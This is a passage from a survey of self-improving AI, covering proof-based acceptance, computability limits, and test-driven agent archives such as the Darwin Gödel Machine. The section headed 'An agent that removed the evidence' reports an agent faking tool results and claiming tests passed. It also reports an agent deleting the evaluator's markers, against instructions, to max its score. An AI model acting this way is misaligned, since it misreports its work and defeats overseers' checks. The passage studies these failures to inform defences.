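The trick works because the program only has to prove that its future proofs will exist, not that they will be right. An outside observer still has to trust T in order to conclude that the whole chain will take the chocolate. Payor noted that the idea was at least 13 years old and that it was brittle. For instance, the program rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, even though that successor would be fine if T's proofs are right.

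### Is the Gödel machine affected?

One can argue that the Gödel machine escapes the obstacle because its target theorem compares the utility of two options without referring to the reliability of proofs. Schmidhuber expected rewrites that only speed up the proof searcher to be easy to justify. The same searcher runs whether or not the machine makes such a change, so any faults in it might seem to cancel out.

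But they don't cancel exactly. A faster searcher finds later rewrites sooner, which is an advantage only if those rewrites are good. The machine will make a rewrite only after proving that it is good, so to conclude that the later rewrites will be good, it still needs a proof that its proofs are right.

The sorting machine has the same problem with its faster routine. It can easily prove a limit on what it would earn by waiting, but it cannot easily prove that the rewrite would earn 359,999 units, because the rewritten machine keeps its searcher, which might later install something worse. The machine can rule this out by trusting its future proofs, which Löb's theorem makes difficult, or by finding a special argument, such as a proof that no further rewrite is possible in the time left. It could also delete the searcher as part of the rewrite, so that it would only have to prove facts about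 an ordinary sorting program.

The obstacle therefore makes it easier for a Gödel machine to justify giving up self-improvement than continuing it. Fallenstein and Soares similarly concluded that, in a design like the Gödel machine, the target theorem would be very difficult to prove when the fallback also relies on future proofs. They found ways to justify minor changes, but only by assuming more about T than T itself can prove.

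Löb's theorem does not contradict Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which applies only to rewrites that the machine has proved useful. Schmidhuber had also accepted that the machine would have to ignore some good rewrites, but he presented these as the unavoidable exceptions expected from Gödel's work. Löb's theorem suggests that they include many of the rewrites a self-improving machine most needs, those that leave it able to improve itself again.

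### Does anyone need such a proof?

People trust their own future judgment and their colleagues' judgment without proof. Samuel's checkers program adopted new formulas because they won games, and today's AI developers rely on tests. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts this approach for self-improving language models and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

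Designers can also avoid the question by keeping the part that approves changes in a protected core. The program never has to justify this core, because people have already decided to rely on it. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Amin proposed that self-modifying programs should have to supply proofs with their modifications, now that language models and verification tools have made such proofs more practical. If a fixed checker examines the proofs, the program can prove that a change preserves a particular property without also proving that the checker is sound.

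These are good answers for most systems people are likely to build soon. The Löbian obstacle limits one method of justifying trust. It doesn't mean that self-improving AI is impossible or that a successor will be unsafe.

They work less well for a system that goes through many rewrites and eventually replaces the part that approves them. If the risks are independent, each rewrite must be about 99.999% reliable for the system to be 99% sure that 1,000 of them have done no serious harm. Fallenstein and Soares thought a self-improving AI would probably use some kind of formal logic when it needed very high confidence in a successor's code. They conceded that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expected other problems of self-reference to carry over from proofs to probabilities, as the procrastination paradox already had.

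Test results are also harder to interpret when the system being tested is intelligent. Demski says in *Abram Demski*, a MATS profile for applicants to a research program, that intelligent agents can "negate otherwise-robust empirical patterns". A successor that has behaved well in 10,000 tests may act differently once it has new options or can recognize a test. Demski thinks there are still "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can justifiably trust another. People trust each other without a theory of this, but they change slowly, can't copy themselves, and have other people to stop them when their judgment goes wrong.

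## Mathematical limits on self-improving programs

Löb's theorem limits what a program can prove about its own proofs. A theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 limits every acceptance rule, including those that don't use proofs.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is about what programs do rather than how they are written. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can always finish and correctly determine whether a given program behaves that way. Examples of such behavior are sorting every list correctly and doing better than the current program.

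*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves the second case with a short construction. Suppose the current program prints 0, the goal is to print 1, and an automatic gate accepts or rejects each proposed replacement. By Kleene's theorem, there is a candidate that can get hold of its own text. It runs the gate on itself and then does one of two things:

- If the gate accepts it, it prints 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no better.
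- If the gate rejects it, it prints 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

Every gate fails on some candidate of this kind. Letting the gate flip coins doesn't help, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time, because an ordinary program could try all the possible coin flips and take the majority verdict. Keeping the gate secret makes the bad candidate harder to build but doesn't rule it out.

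The theorem doesn't rule out verifying a particular rewrite. For example, it is easy to prove that the sorting program still works when it skips unnecessary merges. A gate that accepts only changes that come with a proof will never accept a bad one if its proof system is sound, but it will reject infinitely many good ones. One reason is that some good changes replace a program that never finishes. Proving that such a change is an improvement requires proving that the old program never finishes, and no sound proof system can do that in every case.

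A time limit also avoids the problem. If "better" means printing 1 within a million steps, the gate can run each candidate for a million steps and look. The contrary candidate now fails, because it would have to run the gate, which itself takes more than a million steps. But the gate then measures only what happens within the limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* describes a series of programs that a gate of this kind would accept one after another. With ten tasks, it looks like this:

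| Version | Right within the limit | Right but too slow | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| After 1 change | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| After 3 changes | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| After 5 changes | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The measured score rises from 0 to 5 while the number of tasks the program can do falls from 10 to 5. This can happen even if no candidate tricks the gate. Occasional checks with a much longer limit would reveal the loss.

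### How complex can a successor be?

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) defines it relative to one fixed programming language, such as Lisp. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while the results of a million random coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits.

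Matt Mahoney used this measure in a model that Yampolskiy summarizes. Each program in a sequence outputs the next one, which does better at a fixed goal, and no information comes in from outside. To describe the nth program, it is enough to give the first program and the number n, since running each program in turn produces the rest. So

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + 2 log₂ n + c

where c is a small constant and 2 log₂ n is roughly the space needed to write down n and mark where it ends. After a million generations, the successor can be only about 40 bits more complex than the original, plus the constant. That is five characters of text.

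Some critics of self-improvement have made the stronger claim that a machine can't output a machine more complex than itself. Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample on the SL4 mailing list in 2008. In it, a machine copies itself but adds 1 to a model number stored in its memory. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines are as simple as the first, so some descendants must be more complex. However, the extra complexity is only in the model number.

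Yampolskiy took Mahoney's bound to mean that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice, which is right for facts about the outside world but misleading for skill. A table of the best move in every checkers position would be enormous, but its complexity is low because a short program could compute it from the rules by trying every line of play. Samuel's program already contained the rules. In principle, it could have gone from poor play to perfect play with almost no increase in complexity, but it didn't have enough computing time.

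Kolmogorov complexity also ignores speed, so a slow program and a fast one that give the same answers may be equally complex. *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* adds that an interpreter is a short program but can run programs of any complexity, if someone supplies them as data. Building a successor can be worthwhile even if a machine could simulate it, because the real one may run much faster.

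Input from outside changes the bound, because a program that reads m bits can become about m bits more complex. Levin proved that deterministic processing can't increase the information one string contains about another by more than a constant, as *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains, so a program without input can't learn about the world. But more complexity isn't always useful. If Samuel's program stored 1,000 coin tosses, it would become about 1,000 bits more complex and play no better.

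*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) contrasts a system that keeps taking in new information with a "closed" rewriter, and classes the Gödel machine as closed. The machine's axioms are closed in this sense, because it can replace them only with theorems that follow from them. But the machine also receives inputs and can use them in its proofs, so the logarithmic bound doesn't apply to the machine as a whole.

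### Functions with no fastest program

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some functions have no fastest program. For any program that computes such a function, another program is far faster on all but finitely many inputs. In the version given in *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016), if one program takes T(n) steps on inputs of size n, another takes on the order of log T(n) steps.

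Endless improvement doesn't necessarily produce a usable program. As a simplified example, suppose the first program's running time on an input of size n is a tower of n twos. This is 2 for n = 1, 2² = 4 for n = 2, then 16, 65,536 and 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Each improvement removes one 2 from the tower. The improvements never run out, because there are always larger inputs with taller towers. But for an input of size 100, even 90 improvements leave a tower of ten twos, which is far more steps than any computer could carry out.

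Blum's functions are also artificial, and his theorem doesn't show that ordinary tasks can be sped up forever. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) presents it alongside an earlier theorem by Michael Rabin, which shows that other functions have a running time that no program can substantially beat. Blum's result therefore refutes only the general claim that self-improvement must end at a fastest program.

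Blum's speedup theorem also does not provide a way to find the next faster program. For a function with this kind of speedup, some of the faster programs must lack the proofs that Hutter's algorithm needs, so a self-improving program that requires such proofs will never adopt those programs.

### Yampolskiy's levels and objections

In 2015 Yampolskiy divided self-changing software into three levels. Self-modification need not improve anything, as when a computer virus rewrites its code to avoid detection. Ordinary self-improvement tunes a program but is unlikely to change its basic algorithm. Only recursive self-improvement can replace the algorithm with a completely different one, and do so repeatedly, but he knew of no working example.

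He also collected objections, some of which appear in a separate paper, *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. One is that a change usually makes a program better at some things and worse at others. If one version is better at chess and another at poker, the program needs a way to weigh the two games to determine which version is an improvement. Another is that a program may be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain. This is a serious problem for redesigning the whole program at once, but a program can speed up its sorting routine without understanding the rest of itself.

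His most ambitious objection is an attempted proof by contradiction. Let R be a program that can't solve problem X. If R rewrites itself and then solves X, the rewriting was part of how R solved X, so R could solve X all along.

The argument works only if "can solve" means "would solve eventually". Suppose a program needs an hour to sort a very long list, and its users need the result in a minute. It spends a day rewriting itself and can then sort such lists in 30 seconds. The program could always sort them eventually, but now its users can get the result in time.

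Yampolskiy also conjectured that all systems seeking superintelligence would converge on the same design, a practical one related to AIXI. He recognized that they might not converge if intelligence has no upper limit, or if several equally short programs are equally good. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) leaned toward expecting runaway improvement despite the objections.

### Wenyi Wang's search among programs

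A more precise model comes from Wenyi Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*. It has a finite set of programs, one of which is the best. Each program proposes successors at random with its own fixed probabilities, and the system adopts a proposal only if it has a lower score than the current program. The score is the expected number of proposals needed to reach the best program, so it measures how good a program is at leading to better ones. Wang's example has four programs:

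| Program | What it proposes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the best) | Mostly itself | 0 |
| 2 | Program 1 (75%) or 3 (25%) | 1.33 |
| 3 | Any of the four, equally often | 2.67 |
| 4 | Program 2 (58%) or itself (42%) | 3.06 |

Program 4 never proposes program 1 directly. It needs 1/0.58, or about 1.72, proposals on average to reach program 2, and then another 1.33.

Wang proved that consistent scores of this kind always exist and gave a method for computing them. In simulations with up to about a million programs, the expected number of steps grew roughly logarithmically with the number of programs. Each doubling of the number of programs therefore added about the same small number of steps, whereas it would double the time needed for blind guessing.

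This efficiency depends on knowing every score in advance. Wang acknowledged that computing the scores took longer than trying every program to find the best one. The simulations show how valuable a perfect evaluator would be, but a real system would have to use an imperfect one that takes less computation.

### Keeping the choice of rules small enough

Wang and colleagues (2025) asked when a system that changes itself can still learn reliably from a limited number of examples. Their learner fits polynomial curves, and they measured its flexibility by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a family of rules can sort into two classes in every possible way. For points on a line, polynomials of degree d have a VC dimension of d + 1, so some polynomial of degree 19 can fit the labels of 20 points perfectly even if the labels came from coin tosses.

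The main definition is the *policy-reachable envelope*, the set of all rules the system could reach by following its own procedure for accepting changes. The theorem is that learning is guaranteed if and only if the envelope's VC dimension is finite. "Guaranteed" means that some number of examples will very probably get the system close to the best rule in the envelope, whatever the source of the data.

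Limiting each version of the system separately isn't enough. A family with only one rule has a VC dimension of 0, but a system that can move through infinitely many such families might reach every possible rule. Wang and colleagues proposed setting an overall limit in advance and accepting a change only if it stays within the limit and lowers the error on separate test data by a large enough margin. Suppose the system starts with an error of 30%, the best rule within the limit has an error of 10%, and each accepted change must reduce the true error by at least 2 percentage points. The system can accept at most ten changes.

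The theorem assumes independent examples from one unchanging source and concerns a guarantee that must hold for every possible source. Wang and colleagues point out that modern neural networks often learn far better than such worst-case results suggest. A system whose flexibility grows without limit loses the guarantee but may still learn well.

### What self-editing can't add

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) considers agents that can rewrite every part of themselves, including the evaluator and the part that proposes changes. Let A be a fixed resource that the agent can consult, such as a database. C(A) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some program with access to A can always answer correctly, given enough time.

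Lu's theorem is that if every step of the agent's work is computable using A, and the agent eventually answers every case of a problem correctly, then the problem was already in C(A). The proof is that one fixed program using A could simulate the agent, including all its rewrites, and print the same answers. So if A is an ordinary database, no amount of self-editing will produce a program that can determine whether any given program eventually stops.

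The theorem assumes that all outside help counts as part of A and that time is unlimited. An agent that forwards questions to a new resource may solve problems outside C(A) without changing its own code. Conversely, an agent can keep adding answers to a table, and so answer more and more questions instantly, without changing C(A). Lu states that the result sets no upper limit on practical improvement.

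Lu also shows that an agent can learn a lot from a little outside information. Suppose a teacher uses a secret rule that adds up some of a number's last three binary digits and reports whether the total is odd. There are eight such rules. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary. The third answer follows from the first two, so two rules still fit. If the agent asks about 1 instead of 6, only one rule remains, and the agent can answer correctly for every whole number without the teacher. Three answers are enough because the agent knew the form of the rule beforehand.

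### Limits on speed

Suppose two programs improve themselves without outside help, one halving its running time every week and the other every century. Rice's theorem applies equally to both, the bound on complexity is the same function of the number of rewrites, and neither can solve a problem that was outside C(A) at the start. These results are about what is computable and don't reflect the difference in speed, which is what most practical claims about self-improvement are about.

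Limits on speed have to come from more specific results. Sorting 1,000 numbers by comparing pairs takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case, because each comparison has only two outcomes and the numbers can be in 1,000! different orders. Merge sort needs at most 8,977, so rewriting a program that uses it can't reduce the worst-case number of comparisons by more than about 5% if the program still sorts by comparing pairs. The program could still get faster by making each comparison quicker or by using a method that doesn't compare pairs.

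For many harder problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, a similar limit depends on whether P equals NP, which is still unknown. If P and NP are different, no amount of self-improvement will produce a program that solves every case exactly and quickly. A program might still solve most of the cases people care about, or find routes that are nearly as short as the best one. Designing a better AI system is much harder to define than either task, and none of these theorems gives a minimum time for it.

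## Accepting a change by proof, by statistics or by test score

Rice's theorem means that no acceptance rule can be right about every possible change. A designer therefore has to choose which mistakes to risk and how much computing to spend on avoiding the rest. The main options are:

| Acceptance rule | What it guarantees | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | Only that the program got this score on these tests | Running the tests | Luck, or a program that games the tests |
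| Statistical test | A limit on the risk of ever accepting a useless change | Often thousands of comparisons per change | It misses small improvements |
| Proof | That the proven statement is true if the axioms are | Finding a proof, if there is one | It rejects good changes that it can't prove good |

### An archive of coding agents

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with coding tests. They argued that, in practice, nobody can prove whether a change to an AI agent will help. For example, a new testing tool may work well in one setup and confuse the agent in another.

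Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a scaffold, the ordinary code, prompts and tools around the model that turn it into an agent. At first the scaffold has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The agent can rewrite its scaffold, but the model stays frozen. Each round has five steps:

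1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. Another model, o1, usually reads the log of one task that the parent failed, and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own scaffold to make the improvement, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 coding tasks, and on up to 200 if it does well.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

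The acceptance rule is therefore very loose, and scores matter mainly in the choice of parents. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c)

where s is its score and c is its number of working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05. An agent that solves a fifth of the tasks and has no children gets almost the same weight, 0.047, so the search keeps returning to agents it has neglected.

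After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best score on a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part of the system changed, scoring them on subsets of both benchmarks:

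| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive reduced performance the most. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents, as also happened in some Avida populations.

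The SWE-bench improvements also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best scaffold scored 59.5% with it, and the original scored 19.0%. The best Polyglot scaffold showed a smaller gain with that model, scoring 36.8% to the original's 35.6%.

### An agent that removed the evidence

During long tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one case, its output showed six tests as passed when it had run none of them. Zhang and colleagues ran their system again to try to stop this. The scaffold added markers to the log whenever the agent ran a tool. If the model's own text contained these markers, the evaluator counted it as an imitated tool call.

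One agent got the maximum score of 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the code that wrote the markers the evaluator relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool results, but the evaluator could no longer detect them. Another agent had made real progress on the problem but scored only 1.67, so selecting the agent with the highest score would have been a mistake.

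As with Eurisko's H59, the program could edit the records used to determine its score, so those records belong in the protected core. Zhang and colleagues had already hidden the checking functions from the agents, which made gaming less common but did not prevent it.

### Did the agents learn from their failures?

A rising score doesn't show what caused the rise. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, used the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine to test whether its edits fixed the failures that had prompted them. The system had chosen at random which failed task to show the model o1, so the parent's other failures were a fair comparison. Over 145 edits, the children solved the chosen task 8.3% of the time and the parent's other failed tasks 11.6% of the time. The test had a 96% chance of detecting an advantage of 10 percentage points for the chosen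 task, so a large effect is unlikely.

The feedback is still of some use because o1's instructions were to propose general improvements. For three different failures, it proposed letting the agent edit a range of lines. But the average SWE-bench edit in the main run did little good, fixing about seven of 58 tasks and breaking about six.

Selection could still have produced the rise in scores. In simulations where some edits helped and others hurt, with no effect on average, the best score typically reached 51%, almost exactly what the real system achieved. Other explanations fit too, but the result undermines the idea that better agents made better edits. In the logs, edits by high-scoring parents raised scores no more than edits by low-scoring ones.

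On SWE-bench, 49% of self-editing agents' attempts produced a working agent, compared with 33% of the original agent's attempts. This may explain why the self-editing agents beat the version where the original agent made every edit. They did get better at improving themselves, but this kind of gain is limited because the share can't go above 100%.

Feedback had a clearer effect in controlled experiments where small models revised their own written instructions. Qwen3-4B fixed a failed question 20 percentage points more often when shown that failure than when shown a similar one. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points, which could be due to chance.

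But fixing the chosen failure didn't reliably raise the overall score. In an earlier experiment, Qwen3-4B revised instructions that contained no planted mistakes. Its revisions fixed the question that prompted them about half the time, but they lowered the total score by 19 points on average, often because the model had rewritten the line that controlled the length and format of answers. In the later experiment, where the model couldn't edit that line, revisions of sound instructions lowered the score by at most 1 point. The experiments differed in other ways too, but this is some evidence for protecting the parts of a program that every task depends on.

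### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, changes how the search picks parents. Its starting point is that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do, as Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*. It therefore pools the results of each agent's clade, which is the agent together with all its descendants:

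clade score = successes in the clade / all tests in the clade

Suppose two agents have each had two children:

| | Own result | Children's results | Clade score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 of 60 | 20 of 60, 22 of 60 | 72/180 = 40% |
| Agent B | 24 of 60 | 30 of 60, 33 of 60 | 87/180 = 48% |

Agent A is better at the tasks, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine will usually pick B as the next parent. The choice varies because the machine draws a random number for each agent from a range around that agent's clade score, then picks the agent with the highest number. The range is wide when there are few results, so new agents have a chance of being picked.

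This is closer to the original Gödel machine, which counts the effects of all later rewrites when it evaluates a change. If the measure of success is fixed, knowing each clade's potential exactly would be enough to implement a Gödel machine. The real system can only estimate that potential from the descendants that exist so far, whereas Wang's 2018 search among programs had exact scores.

A proposed edit has no test results or descendants yet, so clade scores can't rank edits that share a parent. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) tried to predict which edits were worth testing. In each run, they first tested 96 edits and fitted a formula that predicted an edit's success from its parent's score and eight numbers computed from the edit's text. The system then proposed eight edits at a time and tested only the one with the highest prediction.

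With GPT-4o, the resulting agent solved 87.0% of new problems from HumanEval+, a set of short programming exercises, compared with 85.1% for selection by clade score with the same number of evaluations. The 95% interval for the difference is −0.9 to 4.7 points, so the advantage could easily be due to chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two methods scored almost the same, at 86.6% and 86.5%. On Polyglot, the formula scored 2.7 points higher with GPT-4o and 1.2 points higher with Claude.

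These are decent results for a formula whose predictions correlated only weakly with what the edits achieved (0.18 to 0.34, where 1 is perfect). But fitting the formula took more than four-fifths of the evaluations. The method would save many more evaluations if a formula from one run also worked in others.

### Evaluators that change too

Some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no automatic test. The Red Queen Gödel Machine uses AI reviewers for these tasks and improves the reviewers along with the agents they judge. It can also add a reviewer to tasks that have tests, such as programming.

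The search runs in epochs. During each epoch, one reviewer stays fixed and its verdicts count toward the agents' scores, while the search develops rival reviewers. At the end, the system tests all the reviewers on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as code changes that software projects accepted or rejected. It compares cautious estimates of their accuracy, so 70 right answers out of 100 beat 8 out of 10. If a rival wins, it replaces the current reviewer, and the system erases every score that depended on the old one, because verdicts from different reviewers aren't comparable.

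Iacob and colleagues tested this on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, using GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort:

| System | New tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in a standard scaffold | 68.8% |
| Search with clade scores and a fixed evaluator | 75.0% |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | 82.1% |

The coding agents also had the benchmark's tests to guide them, so these results show that a changing reviewer can usefully supplement a fixed test. A panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the scientific papers from the improved writers, up from 21.8%, but this gain is harder to interpret because the writers may partly have learned AI reviewers' preferences.

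To make reviewers stricter, the system collects papers that the previous reviewer accepted and rewards new reviewers for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer that was equally strict with human and AI papers. This method could also teach reviewers to reject good work if many of the collected papers deserved acceptance.

The examples with known answers and the scoring code never change. Like Soar's fixed decision procedure, they stop an infinite regress, in this case one where every evaluator needs another evaluator. They also limit the design, because the system can't reliably detect when a reviewer gets better at judging papers in ways that the examples don't measure.

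### A budget for mistakes

Even a good evaluator will sometimes accept a useless edit by luck, and the risk builds up over many edits. The success-story algorithm had no test for luck at all. Suppose a system tests 100 useless edits at the 5% level, which means that each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the total risk with an error budget. One of their schedules tests the kth edit at the level

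αₖ = 0.05 / (k(k + 1))

The kth edit must pass at the level 0.05/(k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first edit, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), most of the terms in the sum cancel, and the first n levels add up to 0.05 × (1 − 1/(n + 1)). This total is 4.95% for 100 edits and stays below 5% for any number of edits. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the risk of ever accepting a useless edit is at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent.

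The guarantee has several conditions:

- The system must fix the edit and the test before it collects the evidence. Results that helped it choose the edit don't count.
- Whatever has happened before, a useless edit must have at most an αₖ chance of passing its test.
- Every test uses up its share of the budget, including failed and interrupted ones, and restarting the system doesn't reset the count.
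- The evaluator, the test data and the record of the budget must belong to the protected core.
- The measure of success must stay the same. A system that changes its evaluators, like the Red Queen Gödel Machine, would need a separate argument for each change.

The system also needs a lot of evidence. For a simple version of the test, Wu and colleagues show that this many comparisons between the old and new versions are enough:

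n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

Here μ is the true improvement and β is the acceptable chance of missing it. For an improvement of 5 percentage points and a 10% chance of missing it, the formula gives about 9,500 comparisons for the first edit and 20,100 for the hundredth. Better tests can require fewer comparisons, but the Darwin Gödel Machine tested even its best agents on only 200 tasks.

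In one experiment, a program repeatedly adjusted a method for calculating integrals. When it accepted changes after a quick check on eight problems, it made at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. With the error budget, it made no such changes and its final success rate was slightly higher (77.7% instead of 75.8%), but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. When it instead tested each change carefully at a constant 5% level, it also made no useless or harmful changes, and it needed fewer evaluations than with the budget.

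In four sets of simulated runs, the budget cut the share of runs with a mistake from 3–4% to about 0.2%. But the final results were worse in all four, because the stricter tests rejected more good edits, and nearly all the mistakes they prevented were edits that would have made no difference. The budget therefore makes most sense where a single bad change could do serious damage. Even there, it limits only the risk that a change fails to improve the measured score. The agent that removed its markers did raise its score, so that change could have passed.

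Rejecting every edit would also satisfy the guarantee. Wu and colleagues prove that if no test can give evidence stronger than some fixed limit, a system with a budget like this will accept only finitely many edits, even if it runs forever.

### What cheaper proofs can establish

Language models have made formal proofs much less work to produce. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days with little human help. The following month, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such work used to take experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

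The proofs show that 239 small test programs that use the libraries will each finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They cover every input under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Ordinary tests could try only a tiny fraction of those inputs.

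But a program can have this property and still be useless. A sorting library that always returned an empty list would never crash. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof covers only its own model and specification, and that choosing these well has become the main difficulty now that proofs are easier to produce. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but, for the same reason, doesn't automatically trust formally verified software.

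Researchers can reduce how much people have to take on trust. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete program in the machine code of ordinary PCs. Because the proof is about the machine code itself, it doesn't rely on a bug-free compiler.

The Gödel machine must prove a different kind of theorem, namely that a change will increase expected utility. For a simple speedup, much of that proof consists of showing that the new code gives the same output in fewer steps, so making such proofs easier to produce could make some of these rewrites practical.

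Proofs help much less with changes to a coding agent's scaffold. Whether a new prompt or tool will help depends on how a model with billions of weights responds to it and on which tasks people will give the agent. Nobody has axioms that predict either. A developer could assume that future tasks will resemble the test tasks and prove an expected gain from the results, but such a proof would be little more than a statistical test written out formally.

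For such agents, proofs are more useful as an extra requirement. A fixed checker could require a proof that an edited scaffold never writes outside its own folder, while a statistical test checks whether the edit helps. The checker could also require a proof that every tool call still leaves a marker in the log. This would have stopped the agent that deleted its markers, but only if somebody had thought to require it beforehand.

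## Which early ideas survive in deep-learning systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but has neither its axioms nor its proof searcher, so a shared name is poor evidence that an early idea has survived. Some current methods descend from early work through a traceable series of papers. Others do the same calculation as an early design, though their inventors didn't start from it, and many are similar to early designs only in purpose.

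### Mutation by language model

Evolving programs under an evaluator is an idea that comes directly from early work. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs much as genetic programming did in the 1980s, except that a language model writes the mutations.

A project from August 2026 shows how one cycle works. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps, and mathematicians have spent decades lowering the upper bound on ω. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), the evolving program was one that computes such a bound:

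1. AlphaEvolve draws earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt with the user's instructions.
2. The language model writes a change to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new program for about five hours on one GPU, starting from the best solution its parent found, and records the bound.
4. Programs with good scores join the database and can become parents. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, the selection also preserves some variety.

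AlphaEvolve lowered the bound further than the researchers' own optimization had. The researchers then recalculated it in exact fractions to make sure the improvement wasn't a rounding error. AlphaEvolve had earlier found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that had been the best known since 1969.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. The programs it produced were usually search heuristics, each given a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best answer so far. Heuristics that searched broadly tended to work best early on, and those that made fine adjustments tended to work best later. Like Eurisko, AlphaEvolve discovers heuristics,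 but these heuristics don't change the language model or the rules for selecting programs.

People still have to supply the goal, a starting program and the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues usually did this in a few hours or less, but the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding constraints and rewards that led to valid solutions.

The closest thing to a successor to AlphaEvolve is a November 2026 project, though it may not share any of AlphaEvolve's code. In *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) used teams of Gemini 4 agents to improve quantum algorithms and checked the results with formal proofs. The agents reduced the computation needed for a fusion simulation by a factor of 11.8 and made a common routine for calculating arcsines 290 times faster.

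### Edits that don't break the program

Lenat found that simple edits work only in a representation that suits the subject, and he spent years dividing Eurisko's heuristics into pieces a few lines long. AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines. Nearly all random changes to such a file would break it, but the language model that proposes AlphaEvolve's changes has learned from a vast amount of human code which changes belong together. If it adds an input to a function, for example, it will usually also update the code that calls it. The model now supplies much of the fit between edits and subject that Lenat needed, so nobody has to build that part by hand for each subject.

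It also matters whether a search edits a solution directly or edits a program that generates it. In one example from Georgiev and colleagues, the task is to find a graph of 50 points with as many connections as possible but no triangles or four-sided loops. A search could add and remove connections one at a time, but the best graph is very regular, so a short program can generate it. Lenat and Brown had similarly attributed AM's success to the fact that many useful mathematical ideas are short programs in Lisp. The ideas are similar, but AlphaEvolve's methods come from evolutionary search, not from Eurisko.

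Using a better model to propose candidates doesn't always improve the search. On one simple problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but still cost less overall. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheap ones, perhaps because the weaker models added variety.

### Fast weights and attention

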